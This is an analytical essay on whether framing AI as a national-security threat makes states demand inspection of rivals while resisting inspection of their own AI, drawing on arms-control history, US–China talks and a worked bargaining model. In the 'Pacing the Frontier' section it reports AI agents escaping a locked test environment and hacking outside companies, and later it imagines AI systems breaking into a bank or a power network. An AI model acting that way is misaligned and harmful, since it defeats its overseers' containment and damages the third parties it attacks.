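# Security Framing of AI: Demand for Verification and Resistance to Inspection

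## The claim and the terms it uses

Security framing presents an issue as a threat to the nation that justifies exceptional measures. Scholars of international relations call this process securitization, and some have studied it in talk about artificial intelligence (AI). Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, traced securitization through twenty-five American texts by government bodies, technical organizations and news media. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the Chinese central government is turning AI into a security matter to mobilize the rest of the country. Researchers have also been drafting international agreements on AI that would require states to check on each other. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), common proposals include international institutions that monitor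 compliance with standards and detect unauthorized AI development.

One argument holds that the framing gets in the way of the checking. It has two halves. Security framing raises a state's wish for assurance about what its rivals are doing with AI, and it lowers the same state's willingness to let anyone inspect its own AI work. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A government that frames AI as a security matter treats a rival's progress in AI as a danger to the nation.
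2. Such a government will accept limits on its own AI only with proof that the rival keeps to the same limits.
3. Satellites and spies cannot supply all of that proof, so some of it has to come from access to the rival's facilities, staff or records.
4. The same framing turns the government's own data centers, AI models and research into national assets that it must guard from the rival.
5. Anyone with enough access to check an AI limit would also learn things about those assets that the rival could use.

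A government that frames AI as a security matter will demand inspection of other countries' AI and resist inspection of its own. When two rivals both do this, a verified limit on AI becomes harder to reach.

"Raises" and "lowers" imply that the same state, facing the same rival and the same technology, would want less proof and tolerate more inspection if its leaders described AI differently. But premises 3 and 5, which concern satellites, buildings and secrets, don't involve framing. If those two premises are strong enough, a state might refuse inspectors however its leaders describe AI, and framing would explain little of the refusal.

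Premise 2 has a different gap, because a government that fears its rival's AI may try to get ahead of the rival and accept no limits, which leaves no agreement to verify. Daley (2026) concedes this in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI. His case for monitoring assumes that both sides want some restraint or early warning, and a state that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to join. As for premise 4, some experts already regard cooperation with a rival on AI as an unacceptable security risk in itself. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) report that view in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, but argue that the risk depends on the area of cooperation and that research into verification methods may be a suitable one.

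### Security framing

The standard account of securitization comes from Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver were the leading figures of the Copenhagen School, named after the city's peace research institute. They wanted to know how an issue leaves ordinary politics, where people argue about it under the usual rules, and becomes an emergency. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide that cites the book page by page, lays out the parts of the process.

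In securitization theory, the securitizing actor is the person or body that declares a threat, usually a minister, a government or another member of the elite whose word on threats carries weight. The actor claims that something with a legitimate claim to survive, called the referent object, is in mortal danger. The referent object is most often the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or the climate. Until an audience accepts the warning, the actor has made only a "securitizing move". Once the audience accepts it, the actor can take measures that the normal rules would forbid, including special powers and the use of force.

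In the 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argued that saying "security" is an act, like making a promise or naming a ship. A state official who says the word "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block" the development in question. He added that the state and its elites always have the final say on what counts as a security issue, so people in power can use the label to gain control of an issue.

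For AI, the speakers include companies as well as governments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how AI companies adopted national-security language in their submissions to the U.S. government on its AI Action Plan, and argues that this language turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. In China, according to Zeng, the speaker is the central government and the audience is local governments, firms, intellectuals and the general public.

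Speakers also disagree about what AI threatens. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that American defense and security bodies tend to describe a threat to the nation from an adversary, while most of the technical and scientific organizations they studied describe a threat to humanity. This matters a great deal for arms control, because a rival state is a possible partner against a threat to humanity but an enemy if it is the source of the threat. The argument about verification and inspection concerns the framing of AI as a threat to the nation.

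It also concerns a particular style of national warning. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish threat-based framing, which names an adversary and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action as necessary for survival, from risk-based framing, which focuses on conditions that might lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins. To compare them, they coded passages by theme. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, 10.67 percent of the coded passages concerned militarization and 3.34 percent concerned regulation. The report mentions China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60 percent concerned militarization and 20.32 percent concerned regulation. The American government has used both styles for the same technology, but the two documents came from bodies with different jobs,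 so the comparison can't show what effect changing the words alone would have.

The weakest part of the theory is its account of the audience. The review article *'Securitization' revisited* points out that Buzan and his co-authors required the audience's acceptance but hardly explained how to tell whether it had accepted. One scholar it discusses treats a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, which helps, although policies change by degrees. There can also be several audiences that respond differently. In 2003, Tony Blair won a vote in Parliament for the invasion of Iraq without winning over the British public. For an AI agreement, the audiences that matter are those who could block it or would have to carry it out: legislators, security agencies, and the companies that own the machines.

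A security framing can still be accurate. Securitization theorists hold that the status of "security issue" comes from the exchange between speaker and audience, not from objective features of the thing described. Their standard example is that traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet governments have treated terrorism as the emergency. A threat goes through the same process whether officials exaggerate it or describe it accurately. So three things need to be kept separate: the framing, or what people in authority say about AI and get others to accept; the rivalry, or the contest between states for power and wealth; and the dangers, or what AI could actually do, such as helping terrorists build weapons or escaping human control. Two states can be bitter rivals in AI while their leaders discuss it purely as industrial policy, and a stolen AI model would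 still be a loss to its owner.

The theory also does not settle which exceptional measures follow. Secrecy is one possibility, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that securitization would probably also be needed before a government or an intergovernmental agency could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability, because ordinary politics would not support anything so intrusive. Their coding of the texts does not test this conjecture. If it is right, the security framing could lead to more inspection as well as more resistance to it.

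### Monitoring, verification and inspection

People use these words loosely, but the argument depends on keeping them distinct. Suppose two states, A and B, agree that neither will keep more than 100 long-range missiles.

Suppose State A uses satellites to photograph State B's missile silos and counts 96. Collecting that information is monitoring. The satellites are part of A's national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, which it uses without the other side's cooperation.

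The photographs alone cannot show A whether B is keeping the agreement, because B might have other missiles on trucks in a forest or under a factory roof. Verification is the judgment A's government makes about compliance after weighing the 96 missiles it can see against any it may have missed. That judgment is partly political. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that instruments have known limits but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Two parties in A's parliament could look at the same photographs and disagree about whether the agreement is verifiable, and an opponent of the treaty can always argue that B may have hidden missiles. Enforcement, which is separate, is what A does after it concludes that B has cheated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes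 the same division in nuclear affairs, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council, for a response.

Now suppose that B lets A's officers walk through its missile bases and count the missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this kind of on-site inspection for a whole class of missiles in the INF Treaty of 1987. It is still monitoring, since the officers bring home information and their government judges it, but it needs B's consent. B could also consent to monitoring without visitors, such as a sealed camera at a factory gate. Either way, A may learn more than the number of missiles, such as how B guards the base or how long repairs take. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the resulting problem the transparency–security trade-off.

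Resistance to inspection is narrower than resistance to verification. A state can sincerely want to verify a limit and accept observation by its rival's satellites, yet refuse to allow foreign inspectors into its facilities.

### Limits on AI

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers produce it in a training run, in which computers feed the model enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. The computers sit in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips with the power supply and cooling they need. Baker and colleagues describe AI development as large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. Because the finished weights fit in a file, a model is much easier to steal than a missile. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training, and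 the original owner still has it too.

An AI limit is an agreed restriction on developing or using AI systems. Baker and colleagues list hypothetical rules, such as requiring developers to test their most advanced models regularly for dangerous capabilities, stop developing a model while it poses unmanageable risks, publish the amount of computation used to make each model, or follow restrictions on models specialized for military purposes. They argue that a verifier checking compliance with almost any of these rules must first establish which models, data and code the developer used.

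The simplest limit to picture is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run must be declared or is banned. "Compute" is the field's shorthand for computation, counted in single arithmetic operations. The sum is short:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

For example, if 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the run uses about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, below a threshold of 10²⁶. With 20,000 chips, the run would cross that threshold on about the 58th day. An outsider who knew how many chips the run used, how fast they ran and for how long could do this calculation without looking at the model.

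Much of the work on verifiable AI limits starts from compute. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. Daley calls monitoring computing resources the most straightforward option. The chips and their power supply are physical and visible, a few suppliers dominate the supply chain, and a large run leaves evidence before the model is finished, when there is still time to react. Baker and colleagues also base their scheme on accounting for chips, because other ingredients such as electricity have many uses besides AI. A high threshold also exempts small users. A rule on small-scale computing might require checks on consumer hardware, which few governments could carry out and few citizens would welcome.

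Compute is an imperfect proxy for what people worry about. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of operations, so a run that stays under the threshold today may produce a model that the threshold was meant to prevent. Some newer systems also become more capable by computing longer when they answer a question, without a new training run. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect proof that a run used fewer than some number of operations would not show that the number was well chosen. Daley treats training compute as a warning sign that is useful for now and expects what is monitored to change with the technology.

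## Whether security framing makes states want proof about rivals

The first half of the argument depends on premise 2, that a government afraid of its rival's AI will accept limits on its own AI only with proof that the rival is keeping to them too. But a government that intensely fears a rival may instead want intelligence about it, warning of surprises, or a lead so large that the rival's behavior stops mattering. Only the wish for proof is a demand for verification, and officials who talk about security rarely say which of these they want.

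### Proof, intelligence, warning and a lead

Suppose the leaders of State A have persuaded their public that State B's AI program endangers the nation.

If states A and B have agreed to train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations, A will want proof that B's biggest runs stay under that number. Wanting such proof makes sense only where a limit exists or has been proposed, because otherwise B has no promise to break.

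A will also want intelligence, such as how many advanced chips B owns, how good its unreleased models are and which laboratories work for its army. A's generals want to know these things with or without an agreement, and an inspection is one way to find out. In 1951 the CIA considered what would happen if American and Soviet inspectors verified a count of each other's armed forces. Coe and Vaynman report in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the agency expected each side to pick up "collateral" information on matters outside the count, including weapon quality and training standards. It expected the United States to gain relatively more of this information because Soviet society was closed. A government that expects to learn more than its rival from mutual inspections has a reason to ask for them even if it cares little about the agreement.

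Warning is early notice of things that might otherwise surprise or alarm A, such as an enormous training run that B is about to begin or a break-in by one of B's AI systems at a power company's network. Daley calls reciprocal warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, because both sides can keep developing AI. Whether warning involves verification depends on the terms. Under Daley's system of declared training runs, a joint body would compare each state's records with an inventory of its chips, giving A some assurance that B has no undeclared run. If B only promises to telephone after an accident, A has to trust B to do so.

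State A may also want to stay so far ahead that it can ignore what State B does. That requires no agreement, and a limit on A's own AI would make that harder.

Fear of B could plausibly strengthen all of these wishes. Premise 2 requires it to strengthen the wish for proof, and the Cold War offers some evidence that it does. Coe and Vaynman argue that American doves were more willing to accept the light monitoring that Moscow preferred, while hawks thought it too weak to ensure compliance. Both groups faced the same rival and had the same satellites, but the hawks saw more danger and asked for more proof. Most American assessments of proposed monitoring also focused on whether the United States would catch the Soviets cheating. Senators repeatedly raised the same worry when they debated SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons.

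This evidence is hard to interpret because some hawks may have wanted no treaty at all. A senator who insists on finding every last missile might be worried about that missile or might be trying to sink the treaty, and the demand alone doesn't show which. Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement could propose "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", demanding more and more certainty until the agreement collapses.

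Even a frightened government with a limit to enforce may not press for inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no standing system for checking compliance. By 1991 the United States knew that the Soviet Union had run an enormous biological weapons program despite the ban. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose history of that program Coe and Vaynman quote, concluded that Washington gave up the chance to inspect Russian biodefense sites "primarily to protect its own biodefense program". American officials may well have wanted proof that the Soviet program had ended, but they did not demand it because they cared more about keeping inspectors out of their own laboratories.

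### Proposals made to be refused

A government can also demand proof that it doesn't want. Drawing on a 1988 chapter by Rose Gottemoeller, Coe and Vaynman write that during the Cold War the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe on its own territory, because it was confident that Moscow would object. The Soviet refusal gave Washington what they call the "moral high ground".

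State A can offer to limit its weapons if inspectors can go everywhere, knowing that State B will refuse. A then keeps its weapons, never has to open a base, and can tell the world that B must be hiding something. The risk for A is that B might accept. Washington had called for access "anytime, anywhere" for years, but by 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering more intrusive inspection than the Americans would accept.

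An American proposal of 1964 shows that sincere and insincere demands for proof can be hard to tell apart. The United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defenses, with extensive on-site inspection. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. According to a senior American official whom the journalist John Newhouse consulted for his history of the SALT talks, inspection was "really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians". Officials in Washington feared that inspectors checking for new re-entry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, would learn about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past missile defenses. They decided that such inspections were not in the American interest, but also that without more observation they couldn't tell whether the Soviets were complying, which ruled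 out any deal. So the Americans did need the proof they asked for, but they were unwilling to give the same proof in return.

The Soviet Union usually refused inspection, but at one stage of the same negotiations it proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them. Coe and Vaynman presume that Moscow wanted to be sure of catching American cheating.

Twenty years later the same problem divided the American government. In March 1984 the CIA prepared a memorandum, since made public, for a National Security Council meeting on an American draft of a treaty banning chemical weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted inspectors to have "unimpeded" access to all military or government-owned facilities. The intelligence community, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed this. They argued that the Soviet Union could then get into a sensitive American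 base or intelligence site unrelated to chemical weapons just by filing a complaint that the United States was cheating. They did not think the United States should "table proposals it cannot itself accept".

The passages that Coe and Vaynman quote don't explain the Defense Department's motive. If its officials expected the Soviets to refuse, their proposal carried no risk. If they expected the Soviets to accept, they were ready to let Soviet inspectors into American bases on terms that the military's own chiefs considered dangerous. All these officials regarded the Soviet Union as a serious threat, but some cited the threat as a reason to inspect and others as a reason not to be inspected. It is therefore risky to infer what "a state" wants from what one of its departments proposes.

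Governments that sincerely want verification tend to show it in their conduct. In 1963 American negotiators bargained over the number of yearly inspections under a test ban, asking for seven while Khrushchev offered three. A government hoping for a refusal has little reason to bargain. Washington also stopped insisting on inspections during the talks that led to the 1972 SALT I agreement, once satellites could count Soviet missile launchers well enough, which suggests it had wanted the count more than the access. If a government proposes that inspectors be allowed into any AI data center in the world, one sign of its sincerity would be whether its own intelligence agencies have agreed to the same terms.

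### "Pacing the Frontier"

One of the most prominent requests for international controls on AI in 2026 came from people who build it. On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers, who later numbered more than 1,300, included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

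Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the full letter. The signatories mainly worried that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that society may need a way to buy time, but that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request of the U.S. government was that it support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, or for Washington to limit anything yet.

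The letter does not contain the words "verification", "inspection" or "China". The signatories mentioned monitoring only in passing, as work already under way on the release of new models. The "tools" they had in mind could include ways for one country to check another's training runs, but could equally be legal powers, shared safety tests or a forum where officials meet. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories may have been thinking of their regulators. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models entirely for several weeks.

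Some signatories' own statements were much closer to a demand for verification than the letter was. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that transparency at home would not solve an international race and called for the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought the United States and China would be enough to start with.

The signatories warned that AI could escape human control and threaten people in every country, and they mentioned competition between countries only to explain why nobody will slow down alone. This is closer to what Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call risk-based framing than to threat-based framing, so the letter only weakly supports the idea that fear of a rival creates demand for proof. If anything, it suggests that a shared danger might create that demand more readily. Even this is uncertain, because the signatories speak only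 for themselves. They made up about 4 percent of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, and none of them has to decide whether to let Chinese inspectors into an American data center.

### The US–China dialogue

Governments have moved more slowly. Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, and the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), used Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. In a passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House described a U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by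 November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same three points but called the subject AI.

Neither passage mentions verification, inspection or any restriction on AI that a country could violate. The governments agreed to exchange views and notify each other of incidents. They did not define an "incident", as Stan (2026) noted of the American text in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security.

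Suppose a Chinese company's AI system breaks into an American bank. Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington that the attack was an accident, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But the announcement gives Washington no right to see the company's records and no way to learn of incidents Beijing keeps quiet. Moscow and Washington set up a hotline in 1963, the same year their dispute over inspections kept underground tests out of the test-ban treaty. States can arrange warnings much more easily than proof, partly because the side giving a warning chooses what to disclose.

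In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat fuller agenda. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This comes closest to verification, but American officials could learn how Chinese laboratories say they test models without learning whether anyone had tested a particular model or what the tests had found.

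Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the new dialogue there, and The Korea Times had taken the promised "exchange" to mean this meeting. If officials also held a separate round in November, neither government appears to have published its outcome. Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said on American television that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks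 contained this agreement.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the pledge is some evidence against premise 2. Two governments that treat each other as rivals in AI accepted a limit on its military use, and neither is known to have asked for proof of compliance. Proof would also be very hard to get. Satellite images can't show whether an officer or a computer program chose a target, and generals are unlikely to let foreign inspectors watch them make decisions.

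One explanation is that each government already intends to keep people in charge of its major military operations, so it gives up nothing by promising and has little reason to suspect the other of cheating. States demand proof when they think the other side would gain by breaking the rule, and a cap on training the most capable models would tempt both of them far more. Still, they could be somewhat tempted to break this pledge too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The other explanation is that the pledge is too vague and informal for either side to bother checking. In both cases, premise 2 is too broad and should apply only to limits that a government takes seriously and expects its rival to be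 tempted to break.

### Wanting to win

Washington and Beijing may be interested in verification even though the official texts don't mention it. Summit announcements are short, and the two governments have only just agreed to talk about AI, so they have no limit to verify. But the American government's other statements suggest that it does not want such a limit.

The day after Xi's visit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He explained keeping AI closed by saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". After Shenzhen, Bessent explicitly linked the American lead to security, saying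 that American laboratories needed to keep it as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent starts from premise 1, that a rival's AI endangers the nation, but skips premise 2. His answer is for the United States to keep a lead, which requires no promise from China and so no proof that China is keeping one. American export controls work the same way. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which hampers Chinese AI without a negotiated limit or any inspection of American data centers. Critics of the whole argument about verification can fairly cite this. Describing AI as a race may make a government want to win without making it want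 limits. It would then resist inspection of its own AI and have no great desire to inspect anyone else's, so there would be no paradox to explain.

Daley thinks this attitude could extend even to warning. Two states could both want reciprocal warning if they expect AI development to continue, if neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency scramble to catch up after a surprise would harm them more than secrecy would help them. For example, a leader might be six months ahead and have to declare each large training run before it starts. If its rival will catch up anyway, the declaration does the leader little harm, and the leader gets the same notice of the rival's runs. If the leader believes its next model will put it permanently ahead, the declaration gives the rival a last chance to respond. That leader has no incentive to take part in monitoring,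 although a state that expects to fall behind may welcome it.

This helps to explain why the American government could agree to an incident channel while promising to win the race. Daley's scheme would notify a rival of progress, but the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on concerns incidents. The United States could admit that a model had broken out of its test environment without telling China how to build a better one, though the admission might be embarrassing.

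Countries that are behind don't always want limits either. The Soviet Union objected to the proposed 1964 freeze partly because it would have left the Soviets with fewer weapons than the Americans. A country with fewer advanced chips might object to an AI freeze for the same reason and still be eager to know what the leader is training.

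## Why access that reassures one state can endanger the other

Two rivals may both sincerely want a limit, and proof that the other is keeping it, and still fail to agree. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each expects the other to cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that means to comply can let its rival inspect. Weapons can be inspected, unlike a leader's resolve, because they are made in factories and kept on bases. With enough access, State A would catch any cheating by State B almost at once and could respond, so A would not need to trust B or even know whether B was hostile. Yet states rarely make such agreements, and they spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016.

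Coe and Vaynman explain this danger as a transparency–security trade-off. State A may learn how to defeat state B from the same access that proves B's compliance. They built a mathematical model of two states to work out when this trade-off rules out an agreement.

### The model

State A monitors and State B may arm. In each period they divide benefits worth 1 from something they dispute, such as territory or trade. Both value future benefits somewhat less than present ones, at a rate set by a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, next period's benefits count for 0.9 today and the following period's for 0.81, and the endless series adds up to 1/(1 − δ), or 10. Coe and Vaynman use only symbols, so the numbers below are illustrative, and different numbers would give different thresholds.

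Each period runs as follows:

1. A either offers B a share of the period's benefits or takes a costly action against B. The action might be an invasion, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms build-up of A's own. The model treats them all alike, as conflict that ends the bargaining.
2. If A has made an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also brings conflict.
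3. If B has accepted, it may invest in new weapons. Each attempt costs k (here 0.1) and succeeds with probability λ (here also 0.1). Everyone learns of a success.
4. Before the next period, A receives a report on whether B invested. If B did, the report reveals it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring. The report never accuses B falsely.

Each state's expected payoff from conflict depends on whether B has the new weapons. Suppose A can expect 5 and B can expect 3 if B lacks them, and A can expect 2 and B can expect 6 if B has them. Each pair adds up to less than 10 because conflict destroys some of what the two states are fighting over.

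Without an agreement, B will arm, since a one-in-ten chance of moving from 3 to 6 is worth more than the 0.1 it costs. B keeps arming until it succeeds, at an average discounted cost of about 0.53 (0.1 divided by 0.19, where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9). In this example A tolerates the arming, because it can offer B just the 3 that B would get by fighting and keep the rest, 10 − 0.53 − 3, or about 6.47. That is more than the 5 A would get from conflict. With other numbers, A would attack or start arming too.

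B also refuses monitoring when there is no deal, because openness would help A in a fight. Coe and Vaynman point out that B isn't trying to hide its arming, since A already knows that B will arm. In the model, then, a refusal to admit inspectors doesn't indicate whether a state has something forbidden to hide.

### A deal without inspectors

In a closed deal, B promises not to arm but does not let inspectors in. A monitors B with its own satellites and spies and rewards B with a larger share of the benefits. If A catches B arming, the deal ends and both states return to the outcome they would have had without a deal.

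The deal saves the 0.53 that B would have spent on weapons. This saving is the surplus, S. A can offer B all of it as a reward for complying, but no more, because A would then do better without the deal. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 is that a closed deal can work if and only if:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (B's armed value − B's no-deal value) − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is its expected gain from one period of secret arming minus the cost. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the probability of losing it. B loses the reward if the arming succeeds, since success becomes public, or if it fails and A detects the attempt.

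With the example's numbers, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × (6 − 3) − 0.1, or 0.17. The left side reaches 0.17 when τ is about 0.29. So if A's own intelligence has at least a 29 percent chance of catching B in any period, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is well short of certainty because B, if caught, would lose a reward that it could otherwise collect in every future period.

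The more tempting it is to cheat on a deal, the more access is needed to verify it. A country with skilled nuclear engineers could build a bomb quickly, so its promise not to build one needs closer watching than the same promise from a country without them. A limit of zero bombs needs closer watching than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when the other side has none. A also needs less access when it can see more for itself. Warships are easier to limit in a closed deal than cyber weapons of similar importance because they are enormous and hard to mistake for anything civilian.

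### A deal with inspectors

Suppose A's satellites and spies have only a 10 percent chance of catching B cheating. A closed deal, which relies on them alone, is then impossible. B can raise that chance by opening itself to monitoring, which makes the agreement an open deal.

Coe and Vaynman show in Corollary 2 that if A learns nothing useful from its inspectors except whether B is arming, a deal is always possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat. B can then grant whatever access A needs without losing anything. Even if B could build a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly, a deal with perfect monitoring would leave A no worse off than having no deal. If B cheated, A would know at once and would respond no more slowly than it would have without a deal. Until then, both would have saved the cost of an arms race.

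This result matters for the argument about security framing because, in the model, a demand for proof never blocks an agreement by itself. Even if A became so frightened that it wanted inspectors in every building in the country, B would have no reason to refuse them if they could learn only whether B was keeping to the limit. Premise 2, that a frightened government insists on proof, can therefore block an agreement only in combination with premise 5, that whoever checks the limit will learn something else worth knowing.

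The word "always" depends on A being able to react quickly. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short, so B can achieve little between one report and the next. If arming in the example cost 0.01 per period instead of 0.1, a deal would save only about 0.05, while one period of cheating would be worth about 0.26 to B, so even certain detection would not support a deal. If each period were cut into ten shorter ones, with a report after each, a deal would be possible again at a detection chance of about 0.6. For a weapon that is cheap and quick to build, how often the inspectors report can matter as much as how much they see.

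Now drop the assumption that inspectors learn nothing else. They may notice which bases are badly guarded or recruit an informer, and A's prospects in a conflict improve. In the example, A's value from conflict rises above 5. An open deal now has to meet two conditions, which make up Proposition 3. One is the inequality for a closed deal, using the higher chance of detection that inspection provides and, if inspection has made conflict attractive enough to A, treating conflict as the punishment for cheating. The other, slightly rearranged, is:

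A's value from conflict when B is open + [λ × B's armed value + (1 − λ) × B's no-deal value − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The bracketed term is the payoff B could expect if it expelled the inspectors and started arming. Here that is 0.6 + 2.7 − 0.11, or about 3.19. The deal's total value is 10, so it can satisfy both states only if A's value from conflict is no more than about 6.81. Coe and Vaynman call this maximum the security requirement.

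If inspection raises A's value from conflict to 5.5, A would still rather tolerate B's arming (6.47) than fight. B can then safely admit the inspectors, and the two need only a 0.29 chance of detection. If the inspection that A needs raises its value from conflict to 6.9, no deal is possible, because A would want at least 6.9 and B at least 3.19, a total of 10.09 when only 10 is available. A might promise not to exploit what its inspectors learned, but it would do better by breaking the promise afterward. B can foresee this, so it keeps the inspectors out.

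The deal gets harder to sustain well before the ceiling. Once A's value from conflict passes 6.47, A prefers fighting to tolerating B's arming, so it has to keep a larger share of the deal. That leaves less to reward B with, so A has to catch cheating more often. The middle column of this table uses the numbers so far, and the last column changes B's armed value from 6 to 7.

| A's value from conflict once B is open | Detection chance needed if B's armed value is 6 | Detection chance needed if B's armed value is 7 |
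|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 6.6 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 6.7 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 6.8 | 0.94 | no deal |
| 6.9 | no deal | no deal |

When inspection reveals little that could endanger B, a range of arrangements will work, some more intrusive than others. But when each extra bit of assurance reveals a lot, there may be no arrangement that tells A enough and keeps B safe enough, even though both would be better off with a limit and sincerely want one.

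In this version of the model, only B arms. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend it to two states that can each arm and inspect, and the main results hold. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, there is no deal. An agreement could therefore fail because of what one rival had to protect, even if the other had little concern about admitting inspectors.

### What security framing might change

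The model does not include framing, and Coe and Vaynman do not discuss it. One possible interpretation, which is not theirs, is that framing changes how much people think the new weapon would matter. Suppose A's leaders persuade their country that a sufficiently advanced AI would let B win almost any dispute, and B's leaders believe it too. B's armed value then rises from 6 to 7.

B's temptation to cheat then rises from 0.17 to 0.26, and the detection chance that A needs from about 0.29 to about 0.50. The ceiling on A's value from conflict falls from about 6.81 to about 6.71, because throwing out the inspectors and arming has become more attractive to B, and the deal must leave B a little more to prevent it. The same change in belief therefore makes A want more proof and leaves less room for the exposure that proof involves, as someone who believes in the paradox would expect.

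The fall in the ceiling is small. The first change probably has the larger effect, since better detection usually takes more access. Suppose that occasional visits give A a 30 percent chance of catching B and raise A's value from conflict to 5.5, while the more frequent visits needed for a 50 percent chance raise it to 6.9. If B's armed value is 6, occasional visits are enough for a deal. If it is 7, there is no deal, because occasional visits are too unlikely to catch B and frequent visits reveal too much. The two cases differ only in beliefs about the weapon, not in B's buildings or secrets.

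Framing could also make a given visit seem more revealing, if officials start to regard more of what the visitors would see as sensitive. But the step from 6 to 7 is arbitrary, so the example shows only the direction of an effect, not its size. The model also assumes that both states know all these values and agree on them. If A's public believed that AI would be decisive and B's leaders thought this was nonsense, A would demand a level of access that B considered absurd. The model doesn't cover this case, which could easily happen.

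### Secrets kept in the same place

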